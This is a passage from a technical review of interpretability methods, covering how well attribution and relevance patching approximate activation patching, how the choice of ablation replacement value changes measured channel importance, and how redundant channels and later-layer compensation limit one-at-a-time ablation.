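| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
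| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

Relevance patching does better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is the attention outputs of GPT-2 small, where attribution patching already reached 0.979 and relevance patching scored 0.962. The gain is large for MLP outputs in the GPT-2 and Pythia models and mostly small for attention outputs.

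The choice of component matters as much as the choice of method. In the same small model and on the same prompts, attribution patching has a correlation of 0.979 with the reference for attention outputs but 0.195 for MLP outputs. Testing it only on attention outputs would have greatly overstated its accuracy for MLP outputs.

The coefficient of 0.195 may not mean that the estimates are poor for every MLP. Jafari and colleagues single out the first layer's MLP, citing earlier work by Neel Nanda, and say that linear approximations can be unstable there. A single outlier can lower the coefficient, and a twelve-layer model has few other MLPs to offset it. Separate coefficients for each layer would show whether the estimates are poor throughout the model or mainly in the first layer.

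Attribution patching does worse for MLP outputs than for the residual stream in all five GPT-2 and Pythia models, but better in the two Qwen2 models and Gemma2-2B. Those last three have gated MLPs and the other five do not, though the model families also differ in other ways.

Qwen2-7B is the largest of the eight models, and both methods are weak on it. The best coefficient is 0.622, which leaves about 61% of the variance unexplained. The smaller Qwen2-0.5B reaches 0.98 with the same rules. Size may explain the difference, but one large model is not enough to show this, and the results for the smaller models don't consistently fall as size increases.

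### Two estimates that disagree with each other

The high coefficients for relevance patching come from one narrow task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applied the method to six tasks and five models, together with a version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over five points between the two inputs. It compared the two methods' estimates with each other, not with activation patching. Their scores for heads and MLPs on the same example had a mean Spearman correlation of only 0.36.

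Two lists that have a correlation of 0.36 with each other cannot both have a correlation above about 0.82 with any third list. So on a typical example, at least one method's estimates must have a correlation of about 0.82 or lower with the true effects, whatever those effects are.

Two differences call for caution before blaming either method. First, Li and Subramani patched in opposite directions, so the two estimates have different references. They put contrasting activations into the original run for the averaged gradient, and original activations into the contrasting run for relevance patching. Second, Spearman correlation gives full weight to the many components with small effects, whereas a few components with large effects can dominate the Pearson coefficients of Jafari and colleagues.

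The disagreement affects which components a researcher would report. Li and Subramani took the top 10% of components on each example and kept those that recurred in at least half of the examples. For the same task, the sets from the two methods shared 23% of their combined components, while the averaged gradient's sets for two different tasks shared 56%.

### The size of the patch

Large patches are harder to approximate because the leading error of a first-order estimate grows with the square of the change in activation. This may partly explain the low coefficients for the residual stream, where a patch replaces everything the model has computed so far at that position, while a head's output is only one of the many terms that add up to the residual stream. In seven of the eight models of Jafari and colleagues, attribution patching does better for attention outputs than for the residual stream.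 The exception is GPT-2 large, with 0.461 for attention outputs and 0.740 for the residual stream.

Zhang and Wang split large patches into K equal steps and apply their second-order correction at each one. Under their smoothness assumption, the bound on the remaining error falls with K². On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. Integrated gradients also follows the change in small steps, but they estimate that it would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor at this scale.

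*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) tests whether comparing estimates with exact measurements for a few patched components can help correct the estimates for others, on the same prompt or on new ones, after accounting for the extra compute. It also warns that accurate estimates for individual components do not guarantee that a circuit made from those components will reproduce the model's behaviour.

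### Features from sparse autoencoders

Many researchers now study features instead of heads or neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something recognisable. A model can have far more features than heads, so fast estimates are needed more.

The evidence that the estimates are accurate is weaker here. Jafari and colleagues applied relevance patching to features in Pythia-70M, for the task of matching a verb to its subject. They kept the features with the highest estimates, replaced the rest with averages, and measured how much of the model's performance remained, but did not correlate the estimates with patching. Relevance patching did about as well as integrated gradients with ten steps. About 100 features accounted for most of the performance,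 whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This shows that the selected features are useful as a group but does not test the estimate for any one of them.

Features may also make the approximation worse, because the network that computes them sets most of them to zero and so has a kink or cut-off of its own. Zhang and Wang mention this error but leave measuring it to future work.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* uses attribution patching to find the attention heads that drive a given feature. It uses the feature's activation in place of the class score, just as the hierarchical decomposition of VGG-16 used a snout unit's response. For a feature related to "on top of", a high-ranking head attended to the relevant parts of the images and low-ranking heads did not. This makes the ranking plausible, but it doesn't measure how much each head affects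 the feature.

### The same estimator on two robot models

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested attribution patching on GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They changed only the instruction between contrasting inputs, for example by swapping "left" and "right", replacing a noun or verb with a synonym, naming an object that was not in the scene, or deleting the text.

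Wulff and Cangelosi patched the residual stream just after a layer's attention step, in the module that generates the movements. Their score was the squared error between the predicted movement and a recorded demonstration. They estimated the effects from 10,000 moments in the recordings and ran activation patching on a subset of layers.

| Model | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
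| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5, without swapped directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

The reported p-values imply about 63 pairs of values for π0.5. With that many pairs, the standard 95% confidence interval for its Pearson correlation is about −0.16 to 0.33, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap between the models.

For π0.5, attribution patching sometimes gets the sign of an effect wrong. When the instruction swapped directions, it gave four layers effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while activation patching found negative effects dozens of times as large. These cases only partly explain the failures, since leaving out the swapped directions barely changed the Pearson correlation. The Spearman correlation rose to 0.251, but that rise is too small to mean much with 54 pairs.

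It is unclear why π0.5 is so much harder to approximate. Attention may be part of the reason, since GR00T N1.7 receives the instruction through separate attention layers, while the movement module of π0.5 shares its attention with the model that reads the images and text. But the two also differ in size, training and much else. The squared error used as the score is curved even if the network is linear, but this probably doesn't explain the difference because both models have the same kind of score.

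Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects accumulate over the layers between the patch and the output, which would make the estimates worst in early layers. Their results are mixed. They report the largest discrepancies in some early layers, but also say that, apart from the swapped directions, the estimates follow activation patching reasonably well in early layers and fall short in later ones. The 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 did not carry over to π0.5, even with the same estimator, task and type of component.

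### Single tokens in a long response

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked the models whether the writer of a post had behaved badly, and in some prompts they added the user's opinion that the writer was in the wrong. They trained a small module that edits the residual stream at every token in a middle layer, so that the model continues as if the opinion had been added or removed.

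They used integrated gradients with 16 steps to estimate how much each token's edit contributed to the effect. For the reference, they set one edit to zero, left the others unchanged and measured how much the effect shrank. In each response they compared ten edits, the five with the largest estimates and five chosen at random.

The median Spearman correlation was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The size of the edit alone gave 0.36 and 0.53, so including the gradient helped, though not very much for DeepSeek.

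The choice of edits inflates these figures. Suppose all ten effects are positive and the five top edits have larger effects than the five random ones, but the order within each group is random. The expected Spearman correlation is then about 0.76. A method that can do little more than tell large effects from small ones could therefore produce medians of 0.58 and 0.68.

The agreement was lower when measured over all the tokens in a response. Im and colleagues suspect this is because most tokens have small scores, so much of their order comes from noise. That is plausible, and the lower agreement may not matter to a researcher who only wants to find the few important tokens.

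Integrated gradients may also disagree with ablation because it scales all the edits up together, so it averages the slope over states in which every edit is weak. Ablation removes one edit while the rest stay at full strength. If the edits can substitute for one another, the two methods will disagree even without noise.

The same difference may have hurt relevance patching, which had medians of only 0.18 and 0.16 on this test. Im and colleagues computed its backward pass with no edits in place, the state farthest from the one in which they ablated.

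## How the result depends on the value put in the channel's place

The score drop depends on the replacement value as well as on the channel. The table lists the main options.

| Replacement | What goes in the channel's place | What the drop measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 at every position | the effect of the whole activation |
| Spatial mean | the channel's average over the positions of this image | the effect of where the channel responded, but not of how strongly |
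| Dataset mean | its average over many images, either one number or one per position | the effect of how this image differs from the average image |
| Class-conditional mean | its average over the images of one class | the effect of how this image differs from that class's average |
| Resampled value | its activations on another image, drawn at random | the effect of having this image's activations instead of the other's |
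| Noise | its activations plus random numbers | how strongly the score reacts to a disturbance of the channel |
| Fitted constant | the constant that changes the network's output least, on average over a dataset | the effect of losing the information, with as little other disturbance as a constant allows |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the input, and partial otherwise. Replacing a channel with zero, the dataset mean, a resampled value or a fitted constant is total ablation. Using the spatial mean or adding noise is partial. The class-conditional mean is also partial if the experimenter picks the class to match the image, because the replacement then contains the information the classifier needs. Using the mean of a fixed rival class, such as wolves for a dog image, avoids this problem,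 and the score drop then measures the channel's evidence for "dog" rather than "wolf".

### One channel, six replacements

Suppose a channel with four positions detects snouts. Snouts appear in 10% of the images in a dataset, all of them dog images, and in half of the dog images. On each image with a snout, the channel's activation is 8 at one position, with each position equally likely, and 0 at the other three. On all other images it is 0 everywhere. The image to explain is a dog with a snout, with activations 8, 0, 0 and 0. The spatial mean is then 2, the mean over dog images is 1 and the dataset mean is 0.2.

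The next table gives the score drop for three ways the score might depend on the channel. In the linear case, the score rises by the sum of the four activations. In the capped case, each position adds at most 2, as if later units responded to the presence of a snout but not to how clear it was. In the threshold case, each position adds only the amount by which its activation exceeds 5. The fitted constant is the number that gives the smallest average squared change in the score when it replaces the activations at all four positions.

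| Replacement | Linear | Capped at 2 | Threshold at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Spatial mean (2) | 0 | −6 | 3 |
| Dataset mean (0.2) | 7.2 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Mean over dogs (1) | 4 | −2 | 3 |
| Resampled value, average over draws | 7.2 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Fitted constant (0.2, 0.05 or 5.075) | 7.2 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

In the capped case, two of the means reverse the sign of the drop. They put a weak snout activation at all four positions, which raises the score more than the one real snout did, so the channel looks like evidence against "dog". The third, the dataset mean of 0.2, gives a drop 40% smaller than zero ablation does. In the threshold case, later units don't respond to weak activations, so zero and all three means give the same drop. So the layers above a sparse channel determine whether its mean is a harmless replacement.

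The least damaging replacement value can be implausible. In the threshold case, the fitted constant is 5.075 at every position, which no image in the dataset produces.

Resampling uses only activations that actually occur, but a single draw can be misleading. In the capped case, the drop is 0 when the other image also has a snout, which happens in one draw out of ten, and 2 otherwise. Averaging ten draws for each of 512 channels takes 5,120 runs per image.

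### For and against the mean

The main argument for using the mean is that zero can be an extreme value for a channel. Suppose channel 1's activation, a₁, is close to 5 on every image, and a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 6), where a₂ is channel 2's activation. On an image with a₁ = 5 and a₂ = 3, the unit outputs 2. Setting a₁ to zero reduces that output to 0, while setting it to its mean of 5 changes nothing. Channel 1 carries almost no information about which image the network has received, so a drop of 0 is the better answer if the aim is to explain the network's decision on this image.

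Li and Janson note that the mean is also the constant that minimises the expected squared change in the output when the output is linear in the component, with weights independent of the component's value. In the capped case above, the output was not linear, and the best constant was 0.05 instead of the mean, 0.2.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call mean ablation "slightly more principled" than zero ablation, arguing that an activation of zero has no special meaning. This is reasonable for language models, where zero is not a natural baseline for an attention head's output. The argument is much weaker for a channel after a ReLU, where zero is the normal output when the filter's pattern is absent. Zero does not have this meaning if the experimenter ablates the channel before the ReLU.

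One objection to replacing a channel with its mean is that real activation maps are not constant. A snout detector's activation, for example, is high where the snout is and low or zero elsewhere. A constant map has no edges or peaks, so later filters that detect them have nothing to respond to. The same objection applies to zero, which is also a constant. In the next convolutional layer, a constant c adds c times the sum of a filter's weights for that channel at every position away from the border. At those positions, replacing zero with the mean m therefore has the same effect as changing the filter's bias by m times that sum. If the weights sum to zero, the two ablations give identical results except at the border.

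The mean also represents sparse channels poorly, as the capped example showed. These channels are strongly active in a few places and zero elsewhere, but their mean is a weak activation everywhere. Finally, replacing a channel with its mean breaks its relations with other channels. If snouts and eyes usually appear together, a strong response to eyes with an average response to snouts is unusual, even when each value is common on its own.

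### Activations outside the training distribution

Critics often object that ablation puts the network out of distribution, meaning that its later layers receive activations unlike any in training. The network's output may then reflect how it handles unfamiliar activations more than it reflects the image.

Li and Janson argue that this objection is too broad to be useful for internal components. The value of one neuron can usually be recovered almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any replacement, even a value copied from another image, creates a combination that no real input would produce. They propose a narrower distinction between deletion, which removes information about the input, and spoofing, which inserts false information. Spoofing can make the network treat the input as a different one or put later layers into states that never occurred in training.

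Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs that relies on a single component to tell them apart. If the classifier only lost this information, it should give each label a probability of 0.5, and the KL divergence from its original output would be log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the KL divergence is infinite. Every activation in that run is realistic, so out-of-distribution activations don't explain the infinite divergence.

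Training can also make a particular replacement value neutral. Dropout sets random activations to zero during training, so later layers learn to work with missing inputs, and Li and Janson accept zero ablation as an accurate measure of deletion in networks trained this way. VGG-16 used dropout only in its fully connected layers, so this argument gives little support for zeroing its convolutional channels.

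The same concern affects control experiments. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* compares single units with random directions in activation space, which it removes by zeroing one coordinate of a rotated representation. If the activations come from a ReLU, removing a random direction can produce negative values, which a ReLU never outputs. This would tend to exaggerate the importance of random directions. Ablating single units still had more class-specific effects, so any such bias worked against the paper's conclusion.

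### Zero, mean and fitted constant in experiments

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested two replacements for a channel's activations, zero and the mean over the training set, computed separately for each position. They ablated a growing number of channels in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tracked the accuracy. Zero reduced accuracy significantly less than the mean did, so they used zero in all their other experiments.

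This result may arise because the channels are sparse, which would make zero a common value and the mean a rare one. But it doesn't show which replacement is better for measuring the score drop from ablating a single channel. Morcos and colleagues removed many channels together, and small shifts in many channels can add up in later units. They also measured accuracy, which can stay the same while a class score falls. They report the comparison as accuracy curves and give no figure for the effect of any one channel. They point out that zero is also the usual choice in pruning. It is correct by definition there, because a deleted filter contributes nothing to the next layer.

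Li and Janson ran a wider comparison on GPT-2 small with the indirect object task. They ablated each attention head and MLP in turn and measured the damage as the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, averaged over prompts. They fitted the constant by starting from the mean and using gradient descent to reduce the damage, a method they call optimal ablation. They also tried replacing activations with those from a contrasting prompt that had the same wording but different names.

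| Replacement | Damage from the fitted constant as a share of this replacement's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with contrasting-prompt damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random other prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over contrasting prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Contrasting prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Fitted constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero did about nine times as much damage as the fitted constant, and the mean did about three times as much. Morcos and colleagues found instead that the mean did more damage than zero on channels. The type of component may well explain the difference, because the outputs of heads and MLPs don't pass through a ReLU and need not be near zero on any prompt. The preference for the mean in language models is therefore weak evidence about image channels.

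The choice of replacement value also changes how the components rank. The rank correlation between zero ablation and replacement with values from contrasting prompts is 0.590, so two researchers could rank the same heads quite differently without using any attribution method.

Li and Janson prove that no total ablation can do less average damage than the best constant. The expected damage from a random replacement is the average of the damage from each value it could insert, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum. They conclude that any damage beyond the minimum is spoofing. This is correct by their definition, which does not require anything abnormal in later layers. In a linear model with weight w and squared error, replacing the activation with its mean does damage of w² times the activation's variance, and resampling does exactly twice as much because the inserted value also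 varies. The shares of 33.0% and 17.7% in the table also differ by a factor of nearly two.

The fitted constant has drawbacks as a reference for single images. It minimises the average damage over a dataset, so the score drop on one image can be large, small or negative. Li and Janson concede that the constant may activate mechanisms that the intact model did not use. Its agreement with contrasting prompts supports using the constant only if contrasting prompts are themselves a good standard.

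### Noise against a contrasting prompt

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with realistic replacements. They started from a corrupted prompt, restored one component at a time to its original activation, and measured the component's importance by how much of the original answer came back. One way they corrupted the prompt was to add Gaussian noise to the important words' embeddings (the numbers that represent tokens at the model's input). The noise had three times the embeddings' standard deviation. The other way was to replace those words with similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" in place of "The Eiffel Tower".

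The factual recall experiments used 145 pairs of prompts and GPT-2 XL, and restored several neighbouring MLPs together. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16. With swapped words, the peak was hardly noticeable. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words, depending on how many MLPs were restored together. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, swapped words gave the more concentrated effects, so noise does not always exaggerate.

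On the indirect object task, different attention heads appeared important under the two corruptions. Noise also made one head appear to hurt performance, although earlier work had found that it helps by detecting the repeated name.

Zhang and Nanda looked inside the model for a cause. On intact prompts, the heads that copy the answer put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Swapping the names preserved this pattern but reversed the names' roles. With noise, the heads put 0.26 of their attention on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring a group of earlier heads that guide the copying heads recovered the full difference between the two names' scores after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. This is fairly good evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing the information, though Zhang and Nanda call it tentative.

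The experiment changes the input and restores a component, whereas channel ablation changes the channel itself. In both cases, a large random disturbance can change which components appear to matter, and even the sign of their effects. The amount of noise is another arbitrary choice. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise than the original studies used, the model can still recover the right answer.

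They recommend taking replacement activations from a contrasting prompt whenever one is available, mainly because this controls what changes. To find where a model processes the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", a researcher can patch in activations from "The Louvre is in", which leaves the language and the type of question unchanged. Ablating a component, by contrast, has an effect if the component matters for the landmark, the language or the type of question. A lesser reason is that patches from a contrasting prompt tend to take the model less far out of distribution. The drawback is that the score drop doesn't reflect anything the two prompts have in common.

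For an image channel, the equivalent is a second photograph that differs only in the feature of interest, such as the same scene with a wolf in place of the dog. Such pairs are harder to make than pairs of sentences. An unrelated photograph also differs in background, lighting and the animal's position, so patching from it loses most of the control that Heimersheim and Nanda value.

### What studies of input ablation add

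Researchers who ablate pixels instead of channels have run into the same problems, and some have tested remedies. In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, Han and Kim (2026) studied models that estimate from an ultrasound clip of the heart what fraction of its blood the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. They replaced the ventricle with pixels drawn at random from the rest of the ultrasound image and recorded how much the estimate changed. As a control, they did the same to another region of equal size.

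When Han and Kim replaced the ventricle in all 32 frames, one model's estimate moved twice as much as for the control. When they replaced it only in the two frames where an expert had outlined it, the estimate moved by 0.0173 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0182 for the control. The second result alone would suggest that the model does not use the ventricle. Their explanation is that the other 30 frames were enough for the model to recover.

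This experiment changes how much is replaced, not the replacement value. Similarly, ablating a channel can mean overwriting only its few strongest positions or the whole map. If the pattern the channel responds to also appears elsewhere in the photograph, overwriting only the strongest positions can give a small score drop even when the network relies on that channel.

Han and Kim chose random pixels over zeros because zeros would create a black patch in the ultrasound image, and the model might react to the patch itself. They argue for this without testing it, and the argument applies only to channels for which zero is an unusual activation. An experimenter could adapt their control to channels by overwriting a dog photograph's channel with activations from other dog photographs, which would measure the disturbance from replacement alone. Random replacements add noise, so resampled channels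 also need the reliability check that Han and Kim ran, in which they repeated the whole measurement in two independent batches and put its reliability at 0.90 to 0.98.

A value of zero can also hide evidence when that evidence is a missing signal. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, give the example of pressure recordings from the oesophagus, in which missing pressure waves can be a sign of disease. Integrated gradients multiplies gradients by the difference between the input and a baseline, so with a baseline of zero, the difference vanishes where the waves are missing.

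A channel's measured importance also depends on the value that replaces its activation. Suppose a channel detects wolves and lowers the "dog" score by the amount of its activation. On a photograph of a dog, its activation is 0, which helps the network choose "dog". Zero ablation leaves the activation at 0, so the score drop is 0. Replacing the activation with the channel's average on wolf photographs, say 3, gives a drop of 3.

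Geiger and colleagues require a baseline to contain no evidence for the class, to be a plausible input and to stay close to the original. To meet these conditions, they generate images of how the patient's scan might look without the disease, and they report more faithful attributions than with standard baselines on three medical datasets. They also prove an upper bound on the error that shrinks as the baseline approaches a perfect disease-free version. This doesn't guarantee that the closer of two baselines is always better, but on a synthetic dataset with a known answer, the attributions got gradually worse as the baseline moved away from the perfect version. To apply the idea to channels, an experimenter could edit the dog out of the photograph and copy each channel's activations from the edited version, though the score drops would then depend on the quality of the editing.

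Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, try to avoid choosing a fill value for hidden pixels. Their method sets the activations for the hidden region to zero at successive points in the network, so that the region has no influence on later layers. They compared it with filling the region with the minimum, maximum, average or zero pixel value, using three CNNs and four datasets. For each method, they extracted the part of the image that explained the decision, pasted it onto 100 plain backgrounds and counted how often the network still recognised the object.

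No fill value was consistently the best. The average did best for one network on one dataset, while the minimum and maximum did about equally well for the same network on other datasets. Switching off activations was the best or nearly the best method throughout. Its explanations were usually larger, by up to about 20%, which may account for some of this advantage because a larger piece of an object is easier to recognise.

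The method is still a form of zero ablation, but it switches off all the channels in one region, whereas channel ablation switches off one channel in all regions. Convolutional layers commonly pad the borders of their input with zeros, so training exposes a network to some places where every channel is zero. Training does not similarly expose it to the loss of one channel that is normally active everywhere. The success of switching off regions is therefore only weak support for zeroing single channels.

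### Measuring the dependence directly

An experimenter can measure how much the choice of replacement value matters for a given network by running the protocol with two different values and correlating the two lists of score drops. This roughly doubles the number of runs.

A correlation reported for one replacement value may not hold for another. In *Deeply Explain CNN via Hierarchical Decomposition*, the estimates for stage 5 correlated at 0.985 with the mean-ablation drops. If the mean-ablation and zero-ablation drops correlated at 0.90 with each other, the estimates' correlation with the zero-ablation drops could be anywhere from 0.81 to 0.96. If they correlated at only 0.59, the figure Li and Janson found between zero ablation and contrasting prompts, the range would be 0.44 to 0.72.

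## Redundant channels and the limits of removing one at a time

Choosing a better replacement value does not help when another channel supplies the same evidence. If the score is min(a₁ + a₂, 1) and both activations are 1, replacing either one with any non-negative value leaves the score at 1. The more often trained networks behave like this, the weaker the score drop is as a reference for channel importance.

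### Measuring overlap between channels

Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, studied ResNet-18, VGG-16 and the compact network MobileNetV2, each trained five times on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes. They asked whether a channel's peers, meaning the other channels in its layer, can stand in for it. Their first measure is the channel's average overlap with its peers:

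R_i = (1/(N − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} −½ ln(1 − ρ_ij²)

where N is the number of channels in the layer and ρ_ij is the Pearson correlation between the activations of channels i and j over images and positions. A correlation of 0.1 adds 0.005 to the sum and a correlation of 0.9 adds 0.83.

An average doesn't show how the overlap is distributed. In a layer of 64 channels, a channel gets a value of about 0.03 if it has one near-copy, with a correlation of 0.99, and nothing in common with the rest. A channel with a correlation of 0.25 with each of its 63 peers also gets about 0.03, although no single peer could replace it.

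To address this, their second measure uses linear regression to predict the channel's activations from its peers. They look for the smallest set of peers, up to ten, that explains at least 95% as much variance as the full pool. Near the input, one peer is enough for 28–48% of channels. In the deepest convolutional layers, 67–78% of channels reach the limit of ten. Because the 95% is relative to the full pool, the single peers are not necessarily the near-duplicates that Safaai and colleagues call them. If all the peers together explain only 30% of a channel's variance, a single peer that explains 28.5% meets the threshold.

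If two channels are identical and the score is a₁ + a₂, removing either one lowers the score by that channel's full contribution. The drop disappears only if later layers also level off, as min(a₁ + a₂, 1) does, and finding out whether they do requires ablation.

### Replacing a channel with a reconstruction from its peers

Safaai and colleagues sampled 2,720 channels from shallow, middle and deep layers, ablated them one at a time without retraining, and measured the rise in average loss. One of their analyses lists 1,409 channels whose ablation raised the loss by more than 0.0001, including 1,069 whose ablation raised it by more than 0.001. If that analysis included every sampled channel, ablation did practically no damage or lowered the loss for almost half of them.

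That is not a count of redundant channels, because removing an idle channel also does no damage, and removing a channel that matters on few images does little damage on average. If ablation raises the loss by 0.1 on one image in 200 and changes nothing on the others, the average rises by only 0.0005, though the score drop on a single image could still be large.

They then tried a substitute. For each channel they fitted a linear reconstruction from its eight best peers, wrote the reconstruction in place of the channel, and calculated

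recovery = (loss rise after ablation − loss rise after replacement) / loss rise after ablation

If ablating a channel raises the loss by 0.010 and replacing it raises the loss by only 0.003, the replacement recovers 70% of the damage. This ratio is unstable when the damage is close to zero, so it is reported only for channels whose damage exceeds a threshold.

| Ablation raises the loss by more than | Share of channels where replacement helps | Median recovery |
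|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 80.8% | 66.6% |
| 0.001 | 84.3% | 68.7% |
| 0.005 | 89.9% | 79.9% |

So even when removing a channel raises the loss, its peers carry much of the same information. Those peers were also intact during the plain ablation, but the loss still rose because later layers did not make up for the missing channel on their own. A regression had to put the peers' information where those layers could use it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that channels share information, but much weaker evidence that the network has working backups.

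The reconstruction can also serve as a replacement value. It keeps whatever the peers can predict about the channel, so the remaining score drop measures the effect of losing information that only this channel carries, within the limits of a linear prediction.

Overlap predicts damage, but too weakly to correct a list of single-channel drops. Safaai and colleagues compared pairs of channels with similar signal strength, and removing the channel with more overlap did less damage in 55.3% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Over 130,400 channel measurements, signal strength and overlap together explained 3.8% of the variation in damage, while the size of the filter's weights explained 2.5%.

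### Removing groups of filters

The sum of single-channel importances can be a very poor estimate of a group's importance. Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues (2020), in *OrthoReg*, removed random groups of 10% to 40% of the filters in a VGG-13 trained on CIFAR-100. They compared the squared change in loss with the sum of the filters' separate first-order estimates, also squared. As the groups grew, the correlation over 100 trials fell to nearly zero. It stayed high in a second copy of the network, retrained with a penalty that pushes each layer's filters towards orthogonality.

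Lubana and colleagues attribute the failure to correlated filters, but squaring could also cause it. If two filters don't interact, and removing one raises the loss by 0.1 while removing the other lowers it by 0.1, the joint change is 0 but the squares add up to 0.02. Orthogonal filters can still have effects of opposite sign, so the recovery in the second copy suggests that squaring was not the main problem. However, the penalty may have changed more than the overlap between filters. The single importances also came from gradients, so some of the failure may be first-order error instead of interaction.

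In their 2019 pruning study, Molchanov and colleagues tested how much a search loses by removing one filter at a time, using the 16 filters in the first layer of LeNet, a small network. An exhaustive search tried every combination of k filters and chose the one whose removal did the least damage. A greedy search removed the single least damaging filter, measured all the remaining filters again, and repeated this until it had removed k filters. For k = 8, the exhaustive search takes 12,870 evaluations and the greedy search takes 16 + 15 + … + 9 = 100. The exhaustive search was not significantly better when few filters were removed.

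The greedy search does well because it measures again after each removal. Once it deletes one of two interchangeable filters, the other becomes indispensable and its measured importance rises. On ResNet-18, Molchanov and colleagues found that importances measured only once, at the start, did clearly worse, even when they came from actual ablations. On ResNet-101, removing 10,000 filters in one step gave an error of 25.3% after retraining, compared with 24.6% for gradual removal.

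Removing one channel at a time works for pruning but not for explaining a decision, because pruning requires finding the least important channels and an explanation requires finding the most important ones. Suppose the score is min(a₁ + a₂, 1) and both activations are at least 1. Pruning correctly deletes one channel, which leaves the score unchanged, and then keeps the other. But when each channel is removed on its own, the score drop is 0 for both, so they rank behind any channel with even a slight effect.

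### Removing the channels that support a prediction

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, searched for the most important channels for each image. They zeroed the last-block channel whose removal lowered the class probability most, retested all the remaining channels, and repeated this until the probability had fallen to half or less. The removed channels form the image's supporting set.

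They used these sets to study attribution maps, which rank an image's pixels. The usual insertion test starts from a blank image, adds pixels in the order of the ranking, and averages the class probability over the steps. Zhang and McMillan ran the test with the network intact and again with the supporting set zeroed throughout, and took the ratio

ρ = insertion score with the set ablated / insertion score of the intact network

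A ratio of 0.4 means that 40% of the insertion score remains. Unlike a score drop, the ratio is computed on partial images and is a fraction of each map's own score.

On VGG-16, the ratio was between 0.357 and 0.424 for twelve attribution methods and about 0.995 for random sets of the same size. The ratio for random sets could reflect redundancy, but it would also be near 1 if most channels were idle on a given image. The long tails that Cheng and colleagues found in VGG-16's contributions make that plausible. The low ratios for the attribution methods result partly from the procedure, which picks channels that halve the probability on the full image.

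The exception was an optimiser that chooses pixels purely to maximise the insertion score, which had a ratio of 0.793. Given suitable pixels, VGG-16 can therefore predict the same class mostly without the channels that supported it on the photograph. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting. It shows that alternative routes exist, though VGG-16 may never use them on ordinary photographs. Starting from an all-black image, the same optimiser made VGG-16 predict a requested class in 94.7% of attempts.

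The greedy search can also miss two channels that back each other up. Removing either one alone doesn't lower the probability at the first step, so the search may add other channels first and stop before it reaches them. The supporting set is best understood as one set of channels whose removal is enough to damage the prediction, and other sets may do as well.

### Compensation by later layers

A later layer can also change its output in response to an ablation. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) discusses the best-known case, the Hydra effect, which McGrath and colleagues described in 2023. When an attention layer in a language model is ablated, later layers partly compensate for the loss.

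Two measurements separate the repair from the original contribution. The direct effect is the fall in the score when the experimenter ablates a component and holds every later component at the output it had in the intact run. The ordinary score drop lets the later components recompute. The share that later layers restore is then

share restored = 1 − score drop / direct effect

Suppose a component has activation a = 3 and the score is a + ReLU(2 − a). The second term is a backup in a later layer that outputs zero while a is above 2, so the intact score is 3. Setting a to zero removes the component's direct effect of 3, but the backup then adds 2, so the score drops by only 1.

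Gradient times activation gives 3 here, because the gradient through the backup is zero while the backup is inactive. This estimate equals the direct effect, but it would be treated as an error in a correlation with score drops. If the aim is to describe what the component did on the intact run, 3 is the better answer and the reference is wrong. Khemais cites concurrent work by Gong and colleagues, who found on nine models that inactive backups of this kind corrupt first-order importance scores.

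Kramár and colleagues found strong cancellation in two Pythia-12B components, where indirect paths cancelled 80% and 92% of the direct effect. These are extreme cases, and they come from patching, where a different input, rather than a missing component, causes the later changes.

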